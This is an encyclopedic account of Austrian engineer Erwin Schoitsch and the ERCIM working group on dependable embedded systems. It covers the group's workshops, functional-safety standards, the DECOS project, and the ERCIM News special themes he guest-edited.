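# Erwin Schoitsch and the ERCIM working group on Dependable Embedded Systems

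## Who Erwin Schoitsch is and what the working group was founded to do

Erwin Schoitsch is an Austrian engineer who works on computer systems whose failure can injure or kill people. He has spent more than fifty years at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology and its predecessors, including the research centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. He retired in 2010 but still works for AIT as a freelancer on large European research projects. In these projects he works mostly on technical standards, getting research results included in the standards and telling the researchers what the standards require.

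Since 2002 he has also coordinated a working group on Dependable Software-Intensive Embedded Systems. It belongs to the European Research Consortium for Informatics and Mathematics (ERCIM), an association of research institutes. An embedded system is a computer built into another device, such as a brake, a pacemaker or a railway signal, and "software-intensive" means that much of what the device does depends on its software. In 2026 ERCIM's *Working Groups* page still lists him as coordinator, but it gives his affiliation as Research Center Seibersdorf, a name his employer dropped years ago. In 2015 the consortium's quarterly magazine, ERCIM News, listed him as its local editor for Austria.

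### ERCIM and its working groups

Three national research institutes, INRIA in France, CWI in the Netherlands and GMD in Germany, founded ERCIM in 1989. Kunz (2002) recalled in *50 Issues ERCIM News* that starting the magazine *ERCIM News* was one of their first joint actions. By the time of ERCIM's *Annual Report 2002*, the consortium had sixteen members, one per country, with more than 10,000 researchers and engineers between them. It is legally a European Economic Interest Grouping, a kind of joint venture that may support its members' work but not take it over. ERCIM therefore does no research itself. It helps researchers in different countries find each other, plan together and apply for money.

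The working groups do much of that. Each one is a network of researchers in a single field and is open to anyone in it. In 2002, a new group could apply for seed money to hold its first workshop. After that, the members' own institutes paid for travel, and ERCIM expected the group to hold at least one workshop a year and actively seek project funding across borders. Researchers could spend one to six months at another member institute, and a group could host holders of ERCIM fellowships. The best group of the year won up to 20,000 euros. This support was too small to fund a laboratory, so a group's research depended on grants its members won elsewhere, and its coordinator mainly organised activities rather than directing research.

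Schoitsch's group was one of three that ERCIM set up in 2002. AARIT, the association that represents Austria in ERCIM, proposed it, with the Seibersdorf centre as the driving force, according to a notice in ERCIM News' *Embedded Systems* (2003). The inaugural meeting took place in Vienna, alongside meetings of the ERCIM board. Its exact date is uncertain, but it must have been before 6 November 2002, when the members met for the second time, in Sophia Antipolis, and probably before 3 October, when the group held a workshop in Grenoble with two European projects. By January 2003 the group had members from nine countries. The contents page of ERCIM News (2003) credits the notice to Schoitsch, the group's founder, and the annual report repeats most of it word for word, so this account of the founding is essentially his.

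The working group has appeared under several names. Its official name is the long form in ERCIM's current list, which the annual report shortens to "Dependable Software-Intensive Systems". Donhoffer and Schoitsch (2003), in *DECOS*, called it the "Working Group on Embedded Systems". Schoitsch (2009) called it "Dependable Embedded Systems", or DES, and Schoitsch and Skavhaug, in a report on the events of 2016, expanded DES as "Dependable Embedded Software".

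### What "dependable" means

Schoitsch defined a dependable system as one that "can justifiably be relied on" for its whole life, in "all possible conditions of use". The definition appears in *DECOS/ERCIM Workshop 2007 on Dependable Embedded Systems* (2007), a workshop announcement on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal. He also named six attributes there and said that different applications stress them to different degrees.

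The antilock brake controller in an ordinary car illustrates the attributes. Sensors measure the speed of each wheel. When a wheel slows so sharply that it is about to lock, the controller releases and restores the brake pressure several times a second, so the tyre keeps its grip and the driver can still steer.

| Attribute | What it means for the brake controller |
|---|---|
| Safety | It does not cause a crash, for instance by releasing the brakes at the wrong moment. |
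| Reliability | It works through a whole journey without failing. |
| Availability | It is in working order at the moment the driver needs it. |
| Maintainability | A garage can find a fault, repair it and update the software without creating a new fault. |
| Security | An attacker cannot take control of it or put it out of action. |
| Survivability | Damage or an attack may degrade it, but basic braking remains. |

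Improving one of these can make another worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a brake computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and that when it fails it sends the brakes a wrong command. An engineer adds a second computer, compares the two outputs, and has the antilock function switch itself off whenever they disagree. If *p* is the chance that one computer fails, the chance that at least one of the two fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is about 2*p*, or 2 in 10,000. The driver now loses the antilock function about twice as often, so reliability is worse. But safety is far better, because a wrong command can reach the brakes only if both computers fail, and the chance of that is *p*², or 1 in 100 million.

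This trade-off suits antilock brakes, because the ordinary hydraulic brakes still work when the electronics shut down. It is a poor choice for brake-by-wire, in which electrical signals replace the hydraulic link between pedal and wheel. Herzner, Huber and colleagues named brake-by-wire as a case that needs a predictable and reliable computing platform. If a car has no other brakes, shutting down the electronics leaves it unable to brake. The engineer then has to add a third computer and use the majority result, which reduces the chance of losing the function to about 3*p*², or 3 in 100 million.

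All of this assumes that the computers fail independently. That is roughly true when parts wear out, but three copies of one program contain the same mistake and will fail because of it at the same moment. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way on its first flight in June 1996, when the main and backup navigation computers, running identical software, shut down over the same error. Such shared failures are a large part of why software-intensive systems became a subject of their own.

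Other attributes conflict too. A wireless link for software updates makes the brake controller cheaper to maintain but also gives an attacker a way in. Schoitsch argued in 2007 that engineers must find the "optimal combination" of attributes for each system, based on an assessment of its hazards and risks. Taken alone, the phrase about all possible conditions of use sets a standard that no real machine could meet, since nobody can list all the conditions in advance. Risk assessment makes the standard workable, though it leaves open who decides which risks are acceptable. *A Unified Model of Dependability*, which proposes a modelling language, starts from a similar observation that "dependability" has a precise meaning only for a particular system and its stakeholders' goals.

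### Functional safety and its standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It covers the risk of a controller releasing the brakes when it should not, but not the risk of a hot brake disc burning a mechanic.

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the basic standard in this field. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Engineers who follow it first analyse what could go wrong and how badly. They then decide how far each safety function has to reduce the risk, and give the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The level sets a limit on dangerous failures and determines how strict the methods of design, testing and documentation must be. For a function in continuous use, level 3 means less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

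Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years. No manufacturer can test a brake controller for that long, and even a thousand controllers running side by side would need over a year to accumulate the hours. In an appendix to Masera and Bloomfield (2003), *A Dependability Roadmap for the Information Society in Europe*, Mieke Massink wrote that finding rare software errors by testing alone takes an excessive amount of testing. Massink recommended adding formal methods, which check a mathematical model of the design, for the most critical parts. Because of the same difficulty, the standards regulate how engineers work as well as what the finished product does. This provides only indirect evidence of safety, since a careful process makes dangerous mistakes less likely but doesn't give engineers a way to calculate the failure rate.

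ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. *State of the Art* (van Moorsel, Alberdi and colleagues, 2009) went through the draft standard part by part, from safety management and the first concept of a vehicle function to hardware, software, production and operation. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether an ordinary driver could still keep control. The result is a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Sudden full braking of one front wheel at motorway speed would rate at or near D. A failed antilock function with a warning light would normally rate lower, because most drivers could cope.

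Schoitsch was explaining functional safety to other specialists before the working group existed. In June 2001 he gave a talk, *The Key Messages of the Standard on Functional Safety* (2001), to a workshop of EWICS TC7, a European committee on industrial computer systems. In March 2015 he was an invited speaker at an IEC meeting on the next edition of the software part of IEC 61508. His *Proposals for IEC 61508-3 ED 3.0 Updates and Extensions* (2015) listed cybersecurity first among the additions. The working group's first work programme also included cooperation on standards, along with joint position papers, one major event a year and joint bids for European research money.

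### The problem the founders saw

The case for the group rested on the number of processors in everyday devices and the growing connections between those devices. Schoitsch (2003) wrote in *Embedded Systems* that more than 98% of all processors were already inside devices that their owners did not think of as computers. The organisers of a seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl wrote in *Software Intensive Embedded Systems* (2003) that a modern car had up to 80 electronic control units. Schoitsch expected "new levels of complexity and risk and new failure modes" as such devices multiplied and began to communicate.

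He followed this with a list of research challenges. Some came from the control of machines. In a hard real-time system, a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure, because a brake command is useless after the wheel has locked. Composability means that what engineers have shown about a single component still holds once it is part of a larger system. A supplier may have shown that a brake controller always reacts in time, but when the car maker connects it to a network that carries traffic from dozens of other units, somebody has to show that it still does. Commercial off-the-shelf components made this harder, since buyers often cannot see how they work inside. But these components are cheap, and cost mattered a great deal. Donhoffer and Schoitsch expected critical embedded systems to spread much further in cars once suppliers could meet the prices of the car market.

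Other items came from "ambient intelligence", a vision popular in European research policy at the time, in which small computers everywhere would adapt to the people around them. Schoitsch wanted systems that recognise people and objects, understand speech and use very little power. He also listed "intelligence", meaning surroundings that learn and act independently, which he presented as a source of fascinating new services. He did not discuss in that passage how to certify a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

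The list is loose for a research programme. Its nine entries are in no order of priority, and dependability, the group's own subject, is one of them. The founding notice was equally broad, with every theme related to embedded systems of interest for the moment. That suited a network that was still recruiting, but it didn't show a funding body what to pay for first.

A more systematic attempt was already under way in the European project AMSD (Accompanying Measure System Dependability), which ran from June 2002 to May 2003 and was one of the group's two partners at the Grenoble workshop. It set out to produce an overall roadmap for dependability research and a separate one for embedded systems, which Schoitsch and G. Hoffmann wrote and finished in May 2003. According to CORDIS, the plan for the embedded systems roadmap was to study the fields of application and their needs, then forecast what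 the underlying technologies, from semiconductors to real-time software, would be able to do and at what price. A matrix comparing the two would show where further work was most worthwhile, and a research agenda would follow from that. Such a matrix should bring out cases like brake-by-wire, which car makers strongly wanted but for which no affordable technology was safe enough.

The project sorted its research topics by date: within two years, in two to five years, and later. In their summary of its results, van Moorsel and colleagues reported that the scenarios behind the overall roadmap all involved systems with no clear boundary, which people would build and extend piece by piece. These systems would face many kinds of fault, with deliberate attack a growing danger. The lack of a boundary makes it difficult to apply a standard like IEC 61508, because a hazard analysis has to begin by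 defining the system. For example, if a car brakes on a warning from the car in front, the analysis of its brakes has to include another manufacturer's software.

Schoitsch presented the roadmaps to practitioners soon afterwards. In July 2003 he gave a talk on them, *Dependable Embedded Component and Systems* (2003), at a Safety Critical Systems Club seminar in London, and in September 2004 he presented the *Dependable Embedded Systems Roadmap* (2004) at an industrial workshop on high availability. When the working group met in Málaga that November, it included a set of roadmap slides in the meeting papers it posted on its wiki, under ERCIM's *Activities*.

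## How the working group connects research institutes

The Málaga meeting was one of five that members hosted between 2003 and 2005. According to ERCIM's list of the group's activities, the others were in Trondheim and Luxembourg in 2003, and in Espoo, near Helsinki, and Louvain-la-Neuve, in Belgium, in 2005. The 2003 hosts were new to ERCIM, and a small specialist meeting was a practical way to bring them in. ERCIM reported at the time that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim had joined in January 2002, and that Luxembourg's research fund, which represents the Henri Tudor centre where the group met, had joined that July.

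The link with Trondheim lasted, as Amund Skavhaug of NTNU became the group's co-chair and has run its main workshop with Schoitsch since at least 2007. What the other meetings led to is less clear, because the group posted agendas for all five meetings but minutes for only two, Luxembourg and Málaga, and its list of such meetings stops in 2005.

The group met again in Paris on 27 May 2009, during ERCIM's twentieth anniversary event, this time jointly with the consortium's group on formal methods. That group works on techniques such as model checking, in which a program searches every state a design can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Such tools suit engineers who build brake controllers or railway signals. Schoitsch (2009) listed seven talks by speakers from six institutions, including one on model checking for embedded systems and one by Skavhaug on starting a special interest group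 at NTNU. The two groups also discussed a book on safety-critical software, which Cambridge University Press had requested after the groups jointly edited an issue of ERCIM News. Schoitsch did not report a decision on the book.

### DECOS

ERCIM gave the working group little beyond the seed funding. Some of the money for the yearly workshops came from DECOS (Dependable Embedded Components and Systems), a European research project that Schoitsch's employer, then called Austrian Research Centers (ARC), coordinated from 2004 to 2007. According to ERCIM News (2007), DECOS sponsored the workshops in exchange for the working group spreading the project's results.

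DECOS dealt with a problem that car makers had created by giving each new function its own computer. In *Integrating embedded systems* (2008), the project's coordinator, Manfred Gruber, put the result at "maybe 70 ECUs or more" (electronic control units) in one car. This design has a safety advantage, because a fault in the computer that moves the windows doesn't spread to other functions. But the extra computers add cost, weight and power consumption, and two functions that could share a sensor may each need their own. DECOS set out to run many functions on a few shared computers without letting a fault in one function affect the others.

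Its method was to fix the timing of everything in advance. All the computers on a network keep their clocks synchronized, and a timetable sets when each one may send. In an example with invented numbers, four computers share a line and each may send for 2.5 milliseconds in every 10. If the computer that runs the door locks fails and sends nonsense continuously, it could block the brake messages on an ordinary shared line. Here a guardian, a device that stores the timetable, cuts it off outside its own 2.5 milliseconds, so the brake messages still arrive. If a computer sends nothing during its turn, the others detect this within 10 milliseconds.

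That protects the line, but functions that share a computer can still disturb each other. *Model-Based Development of Real-Time Systems with the DECOS Tool-Chain*, by Herzner, Schlager, Schoitsch and four others, describes a layer of software that gives each function its own virtual network and an isolated place to run. With the tools it also describes, engineers first model each function without reference to any hardware, stating how quickly it must respond and how dependable it must be, and describe the available computers separately. The tools then check that everything fits, assign the tasks to computers, generate the timetable and much of the code, and produce a single file to load into each computer. The assignment must also preserve fault tolerance, because two copies of a task don't protect against a hardware failure if both run on the same computer.

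Three demonstrators tested the approach. In cars it controlled adaptive lighting and door positioning, and in a factory process it suppressed vibrations during nano-imprinting, which presses very fine patterns into a surface. In the aircraft demonstrator, electronics replaced the mechanical linkage that normally keeps the wing flaps in step. Schoitsch called the flap system "a long-term proposition" that the team had shown to be feasible. The Viennese company TTTech planned to sell a time-triggered version of Ethernet that it had developed in the project, and Esterel Technologies built another result into its commercial software for certified code.

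The group's own part in this was small. ERCIM News called it a partner in DECOS, but *Dependable Embedded Components and Systems (DECOS)*, from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, lists nineteen participants, and neither ERCIM nor the group is among them. The five institutions that had hosted the group's meetings are not listed either, although Donhoffer and Schoitsch had encouraged group members to take part. Competition for places was stiff, with more than 100 organisations interested by January 2003. The main link between the group and the project was Schoitsch, who coordinated the group and was deputy coordinator of DECOS.

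Both ERCIM and DECOS benefited. ERCIM News listed six events for 2007 where the group would be present, including a forum on time-triggered technology in Toulouse and a computer safety conference in Nuremberg. ERCIM and DECOS shared a booth. Schoitsch reported that attendance at the 2006 workshop was free because DECOS paid.

### The DECSoS workshop

The Nuremberg conference was SAFECOMP, the yearly international conference on computer safety, reliability and security. EWICS TC7, the committee to which Schoitsch had explained functional safety in 2001, founded SAFECOMP in 1979. The working group's main activity is now its yearly workshop there, DECSoS, short for "Dependable Embedded and Cyber-physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems".

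CORDIS's *Call for Papers* places the group's 2006 workshop at the Euromicro conference in Cavtat, Croatia, on 29 August, although the organisers date the tradition of workshops at SAFECOMP to that year. In 2007 the group held workshops at both conferences. The official count of workshops reached 21 in 2026, so it must start in 2006 and probably includes the one in Cavtat.

As the subject grew, the name changed too, and by 2011 "embedded systems" had become "cyber-physical systems", meaning networked computers that sense and act on the physical world. Schoitsch and Skavhaug explained that they wanted to stress the link to physics and to partly unpredictable surroundings. "Systems-of-systems" had been added to the title by 2014. NTNU's *DECSoS'16* (2016), the call for that year's papers, uses the term for systems, such as the power plants and control centres of a smart grid, that can each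 run independently but work together for a time towards a larger goal.

Each edition begins with a call for papers. For 2026, according to ERCIM News, authors had to submit 6 to 12 pages by 4 May, at least three reviewers read each paper, and authors heard the decision on 18 May. Two weeks is short for a review, but the workshop is meant for work in progress, which the main conference is less likely to accept. The reviewers come from ERCIM and EWICS, and in 2014 they numbered 15. The 2016 committee also had 15 members, ten of them from Germany or Austria, so it was more concentrated in those countries than ERCIM's membership.

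The accepted papers have appeared in increasingly formal places. In 2007 the plan was for ERCIM to publish them. The 2013 papers are in HAL, a French open archive, according to the entry *DECS@SAFECOMP 2013* in the computer science bibliography dblp. By 2014 they were in a series from the scientific publisher Springer, in a volume that DECSoS shares with the conference's other workshops. The 2025 volume, which includes *European Research and Innovation Projects in the Field of Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), has 43 papers chosen from 61 submissions to six workshops, an acceptance rate of about 70%. DECSoS's own rate may differ.

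The workshop has stayed small. Schoitsch counted 25 participants in Naples in 2011, when the main conference had about 85, and about 30 in Florence in 2014. There were 26 in Toulouse in 2013 and a little over 25 in Trondheim in 2016. The Trondheim programme had 14 presentations, so about half the participants had probably come to speak. That makes for good discussion among specialists, but few outsiders hear the results.

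European projects also co-host the workshop. There were five in 2014 and eight in 2016, and SAFECOMP's draft programme for the 2022 workshop lists nine. The motive is the same as in the DECOS exchange. European grants require researchers to publicise their results, and the organisers expressly invite project reports that help meet this requirement. The researchers get a reviewed publication and an audience that knows the field, and the workshop gets a steady supply of papers.

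The workshop can also outlast the projects presented there. ARROWHEAD, an industrial automation project, co-hosted it in 2014 and 2016, and its successor, ARROWHEAD-Tools, did so in 2022. TTTech, the DECOS partner, reported at the 2011 workshop in Naples on ACROSS, a later project that also used time-triggered Ethernet. Schoitsch wrote that three projects at the Florence workshop were building on each other's results and working towards a common technology platform. Their consortia did much of this themselves, but a yearly workshop where they all report makes it easier.

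### Sessions on teaching

The working group also continued to take part in Euromicro, where from 2013 it addressed teaching people to build dependable systems, a subject that research projects tend to neglect. Schoitsch reported four presentations on this subject that September in Santander, Spain. One, from Magdeburg, was about teaching formal methods, and Schoitsch and Skavhaug gave another on the European perspective.

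Five more followed in Verona in 2014. One covered property-based testing, in which students state a rule that their program must always obey, and a tool generates many inputs to find one that breaks it. Another presented MOPED, a mobile platform for experiments with cyber-physical systems, and won one of the conference's three best paper awards. In 2013, a team from Mondragon in Spain had presented a teaching example on reusing parts of safety-critical systems, and in 2014 it reported its first experiences. This was a small example of what the sessions were for, because people who had heard the plan could also hear how it went.

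By 2016, when Euromicro met in Limassol, Cyprus, the session had widened to "Software and Education Ecosystems", and the organisers proposed adding standards to its scope for 2017. The papers appeared in the conference proceedings. None of the reports on the sessions mentions a university that changed a course as a result.

### ProSE and the route into standards

Publishing results does not put them into standards. In the magazine issue that Merino and Schoitsch (2008) presented in *Introduction to the Special Theme "Safety-Critical Software"*, Schoitsch and Laila Gide, of the French electronics company Thales, wrote that the European Commission was worried because its funded projects were having "only a minimal impact on standardization". This lack of impact matters in functional safety because a manufacturer has little reason to adopt a new method that the assessor cannot find in the standard.

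Part of the difficulty is that a research project can be much shorter than the time between editions of a standard. DECOS took 42 months, while the second edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 2010, about ten years after the first was complete. A project that finishes between editions has no money left to send people to the committee when drafting starts.

ProSE (Promotion of Standardization for Embedded Systems) was an attempt to repair this link. The standards group of ARTEMIS, a European industry and research programme for embedded systems, proposed the project, and work began in May 2008. Thales coordinated nine partners, including ARC, and the EU contributed €720,000, according to *PROSE*, a copy of the project's official data. That is about a twentieth of the €15 million that went into DECOS. According to CORDIS, the partners planned to survey existing standards, work out a method for setting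 priorities, and develop criteria and procedures for promoting candidates over the long term. They did not plan to write standards themselves. They would also link industry and the standards bodies with researchers, and CORDIS lists ERCIM among the research networks to involve. Schoitsch spoke on this subject at the Paris meeting in 2009, in a talk titled "How to Get Research Involved in Standardization".

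ProSE produced its main result, a strategic agenda for standards. Schoitsch and Niehaus credit it with supporting two such agendas, which the ARTEMIS industry association (ARTEMIS-IA) published. The plan also called for a process that would sustain itself after two years, but this part was less successful. Fraunhofer's *Promoting Standardisation for Embedded Systems* gives the project's end date as December 2010, eight months after the two years were up. In 2015 the EU funded another project, CP-SETIS, which updated the agenda and looked for a permanent host for the work. Much of that work concerned a specification that lets engineering tools from different suppliers exchange data. The resulting coordination forum started in 2017 and held workshops that year and the next, according to ARTEMIS-IA's *An essential activity for responding to all the technical challenges*.

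An agenda can influence what a committee takes up, but Schoitsch and Niehaus name no safety standard that changed because of ProSE. They note that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 gave some guidance on individual tools but had not dealt with chains of tools working together, the kind of system DECOS had built a decade earlier.

### What can be traced to the group

ERCIM said its working groups were meant, among other things, to prepare international research projects, but no funded project can be confidently traced to this group. ARC prepared DECOS with Hermann Kopetz of the Vienna University of Technology, drawing on more than twenty years of Kopetz's research and on earlier European projects, and the project would very probably have gone ahead without the group. ProSE came from ARTEMIS, and the projects that co-host DECSoS already have their own partners and money. Work on standards can't be confidently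 traced to the group either. Schoitsch made his 2015 proposals for IEC 61508 as an invited speaker, and he is the only visible connection between them and the group.

Joint papers are a little easier to find. Schoitsch and Skavhaug co-wrote a paper on teaching in 2013 and have edited workshop proceedings together. This work connects an Austrian and a Norwegian institute, but through the same two people each time. Similar links among the other members may exist. Grant applications rarely mention the informal meetings that led to them, so the lack of records is only weak evidence against such links.

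The favourable evidence is weak too. Schoitsch wrote the reports on the 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2014 meetings and workshops, and co-wrote the 2016 report with Skavhaug. The attendance figures are believable, partly because they are modest. But the verdicts, such as "a success" for 2011, come from organisers writing in their own consortium's magazine. The proceedings, calls for papers and project records confirm that the events took place and show who supported them. To show an effect, someone would have to ask the participants what they did differently afterwards, and nobody seems to have published such a survey.

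Schoitsch's working group has stayed on ERCIM's list longer than most. The consortium's report for 2002 named twelve working groups, and only three of them were still among the nine current groups on ERCIM's page in June 2026: Schoitsch's, the formal methods group it met in Paris, and one on image and video understanding. The same page listed 35 former or inactive groups. Being listed as current is weak evidence that a group is active, though, since the page still gave the wrong affiliation for Schoitsch.

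The DECSoS workshop is better evidence that the group is active. SAFECOMP's *21st International Workshop on Dependable Smart Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems* (2026) lists ten papers, six European projects as co-hosts, and a plenary discussion on functional safety and AI for the meeting in Valencia on 22 September 2026. At least two of the papers had an author from AIT or NTNU, the chairs' own institutes. The workshop also had more competition than in its early years. SAFECOMP listed at least seven others for 2026, including a new one on dependable AI in embedded systems, which is very close to the group's subject. Schoitsch and Skavhaug still organised DECSoS, but they left two of its four sessions to other chairs, Abdelkader Shaaban of AIT and Felix Möhrle of the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

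## What Schoitsch's special themes in ERCIM News covered and argued

An issue of ERCIM News goes to thousands of readers, far more than the few dozen specialists at a DECSoS workshop. Most issues have a special theme, a set of short articles on one topic, and Schoitsch guest-edited at least ten of these between 2003 and 2022. Over those years the topics widened from computers built into devices to driverless vehicles, farms, cities and the ethics of software.

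### How a special theme is made

The magazine's editors choose a topic from a shortlist and invite specialists as guest editors. A call for articles then goes out to research institutes. The call for the 2017 theme, which Luxembourg's research fund (FNR) posted as *Call for contributions*, asked for 700 to 800 words and one to three references, with little technical detail and preferably no formulas. It excluded review articles. Authors sent their texts to the local editor for their country or to the central editor. According to ERCIM News' *Responsibilities of authors*, at least two guest editors review each article and the editorial board makes the final decision. The guest editors also group the articles and write the introduction.

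The call listed what an article should contain, including the project's aim, partners, location, techniques and future plans, but not its findings. Such an article gives readers most of what they need to find a partner in another country, but usually not enough to judge whether a method works, because the authors are describing their own project and have no room to set out a test.

Schoitsch also co-wrote seven articles in five of the issues he edited, including reports on DECOS and ProSE. Under the rules, guest editors with a conflict of interest may decide for themselves whether to bring in other reviewers. As local editor for Austria, Schoitsch was also the normal first contact for Austrian contributors.

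The print circulation of ERCIM News fell from 10,500 copies for *Safety-Critical Software* (2008) to about 6,000 for *Trustworthy Systems of Systems* (2015). In late 2026 the magazine reported 2,000 printed copies and more than 8,500 online subscribers, with 60% of its audience in education and research and 28% in companies. It also circulates in the European Commission, which funds many of the projects it covers. The 2015 issue opened with a keynote by Werner Steinhögl, a Commission programme officer, who put EU investment in research on systems of systems at 30 million euros.

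| Issue | Special theme | Co-editors | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Embedded Systems | none named | 22 |
| October 2006 | Embedded Intelligence | Amund Skavhaug | 24 |
| October 2008 | Safety-Critical Software | Pedro Merino | 29 |
| April 2014 | Cyber-Physical Systems | Françoise Lamnabhi-Lagarrigue, Maria Domenica Di Benedetto | – |
| July 2015 | Trustworthy Systems of Systems | Poul Heegaard | 17, plus 1 invited |
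| April 2017 | Autonomous Vehicles | Fawzi Nashashibi | 17, plus 1 invited |
| April 2018 | Smart Farming | Mirco Boschetti | – |
| October 2019 | Smart Things Everywhere | Margarete Hälker-Küsters | – |
| October 2021 | Smart and Circular Cities | Georgios Mylonas | 20 |
| October 2022 | Ethical Software Engineering and Ethically Aligned Design | Georgia Kapitsaki | 15 |

The counts leave out introductions and keynotes. For 2021 and 2022, they cover the articles that the introductions describe. *Erwin Schoitsch*, an automatically compiled publication list that runs to 2024, has no later introduction. It does include a 2020 piece on machine ethics, which appeared in a different section of the magazine.

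Only the 2003 and 2017 introductions carry Schoitsch's name alone, although ERCIM News' *Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) credits Nashashibi, of the French institute Inria, as joint coordinator of the theme. The others are joint texts, and it is rarely possible to tell who wrote which part. The opening of the 2008 introduction is an exception, because it repeats Schoitsch's first sentence from 2003 almost word for word, with "software-intensive systems" in place of "embedded systems".

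### From hidden computers to safety-critical software

In ERCIM News in 2003, Schoitsch gave each industry a vision to work towards, such as accident-free driving for cars and a robotic surgeon for medicine. Most of the articles were about how to build such systems. Schoitsch counted eleven on architectures, methods, languages and tools, and six on applications. He concluded that researchers were mainly attracted to design problems, and that universities needed new courses to keep up. Skavhaug's team in Trondheim contributed an article on a teaching laboratory, ten years before the working group's first sessions on education.

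The 2006 ERCIM News theme, *Embedded Intelligence*, added machines that make decisions. Its articles ranged from a robot cat, which Philips built as a companion for children and adults, to methods for guaranteeing a limit on the resources a program uses. In that issue, Schoitsch and Kubinger described a progression from single intelligent functions to autonomous vehicles, and then to groups of cooperating vehicles, such as cars driving in a close line on a motorway. They wrote that autonomy requires a dependable infrastructure and reliable sensors and algorithms.

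Their own example showed why the first condition matters. Their institute supplied the stereo cameras and obstacle-detection software for RASCAL, a driverless vehicle in a 212-kilometre desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. More than 160 teams applied and 23 qualified for the final. Schoitsch and Kubinger reported that the vision system did better than expected, but RASCAL finished only 16th because a communication hub failed.

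By 2008 the emphasis was on software. Merino and Schoitsch called it the main driver of innovation in every sector and noted that IEC 61508 and the draft of ISO 26262 each had a separate part for it. In an invited article, Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory explained why software needed this attention. The first moon landing used the equivalent of about 7,500 lines of code, and Holzmann guessed that NASA's planned return would need 5 to 10 million. By a common rule of thumb, one defect per thousand lines remains after all reviews and tests, which gives seven or eight defects for the first landing and 7,500 for a program of 7.5 million lines. Exceptional effort might cut the 7,500 to 750, but nobody knew how to reach zero in a program of that size.

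Holzmann thought most of those defects would be harmless, but that a single one could end a mission. The recommended strategy was therefore to prevent defects where possible, detect as many of the rest as possible, stop a failure in one part from affecting others, and have a way to recover. For example, if a complex module fails in flight, a simpler one that engineers have checked more thoroughly might take over.

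Another invited article, by Darren Cofer, Michael Whalen and Steven Miller, reported on a comparison of model checking with ordinary testing for the US Air Force. Two teams checked the same requirements for part of an unmanned aircraft's flight control system. The team using model checking found twelve errors and took a third less time than the team using ordinary tests, which found none. This is strong evidence for model checking on that component, though at least Cofer worked for Rockwell Collins, which had developed the translation tools the method used. In an earlier project on cockpit displays, the company had expressed the requirements as 593 properties and found 98 errors in early designs.

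Most of the 29 articles in ERCIM News that October were closer to project descriptions. Andreas Gerstinger, Heinz Kantz and Christoph Scherrer presented a computing platform for railway interlocking, the system that sets signals and switches so that trains cannot meet on the same track. Tamás Bartha and István Varga described tools that a laboratory at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI was developing with experts from the Paks nuclear power plant to make the plant's safety software more dependable. An Italian team working with the train manufacturer Alstom tried introducing diversity into the development of railway signalling. Diversity is a common defence against shared failures like the one that destroyed Ariane 5.

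### Physics, and systems that nobody designed as a whole

The 2014 theme dealt with the physical side of these machines. Lamnabhi-Lagarrigue, Di Benedetto and Schoitsch argued that engineers cannot design a cyber-physical system with the theories and tools of one field. Control engineers describe a moving car or a power grid with equations in which quantities change continuously, while computer scientists describe a program as a series of separate steps. A cyber-physical system combines both kinds of behaviour and adds a network that delays messages.

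A made-up cruise control shows how this can go wrong. Once a second, it corrects the car's speed by 1.2 times the error it has just measured. If *e*ₙ is the error after *n* seconds, *e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − 1.2*e*ₙ. A car going 10 km/h too fast is 2 km/h too slow after one correction and 0.4 km/h too fast after the next, so the error soon disappears.

Now suppose each measurement arrives a second late, so that *e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − 1.2*e*ₙ₋₁. If there was no error before the first measurement, the errors run 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1 km/h, and the swings keep growing. The program meets its specification and the car has no mechanical fault, so an engineer can find the problem only by modelling the car, the program and the network together.

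That is easy with one car and one delay, but Lamnabhi-Lagarrigue and colleagues were concerned with power grids and factories, where some processes take a fraction of a second and others take years. They thought theories from economics and social science might help too, because people and markets affect how such systems behave. They ended by quoting at length from a roadmap in which a European research network described combining such different models, with firm guarantees about the whole system, as a completely open issue.

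Many of these systems also have no single designer. The following year, Heegaard and Schoitsch warned in *Safety & Security Co-engineering* of "emergent properties", unforeseen behaviour that appears when separate systems interact. For example, if thousands of electric cars are set to charge when the price of electricity drops, they can overload the local grid by all starting at the same moment, even though each charger works as intended.

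This makes it hard to assign responsibility. In a system of systems, several companies provide a service together and promise each other a certain performance in service level agreements. If five suppliers each promise 99.9% availability, each can be down for almost nine hours a year. If the service needs all five and their outages never overlap, it can be down for about 44 hours a year without any supplier breaking its promise. Heegaard and Schoitsch asked, but did not answer, whether business agreements alone were enough to run such systems and how to divide liability among many suppliers.

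Their most important claim was that the assumptions of predictability behind safety and security certification no longer hold for these systems. They supported it with a 2014 conference paper by Schoitsch, D. Schneider and E. Armengaud, so this part of the introduction probably reflects his own view. This is a serious problem for the standards he worked on, because owners add and replace parts of these systems after an assessor has approved them.

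### Autonomy and who pays

In 2017 Schoitsch divided the autonomy of connected vehicles into three levels. At the first, a single vehicle or robot acts on what its own sensors detect. At the second, a fleet or temporary group of vehicles shares information and adjusts to it. The third covers a whole region and aims to keep traffic flowing and save energy. These levels are different from the ones engineers use to grade how much of the driving a car does itself.

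The three levels extend the progression from the 2006 article and separate problems that need different solutions. Stopping a car for a pedestrian is a problem at the first level. An article by Franco Mazzanti, Alessio Ferrari and Giorgio Spagnolo dealt with gridlock in a centrally dispatched fleet, where vehicles that all drive safely can still block one another. Other articles covered ice on small unmanned aircraft and how pedestrians can tell what a driverless car is about to do. Thierry Fraichard of Inria asked in the title of an article whether the driver's seat would ever be empty.

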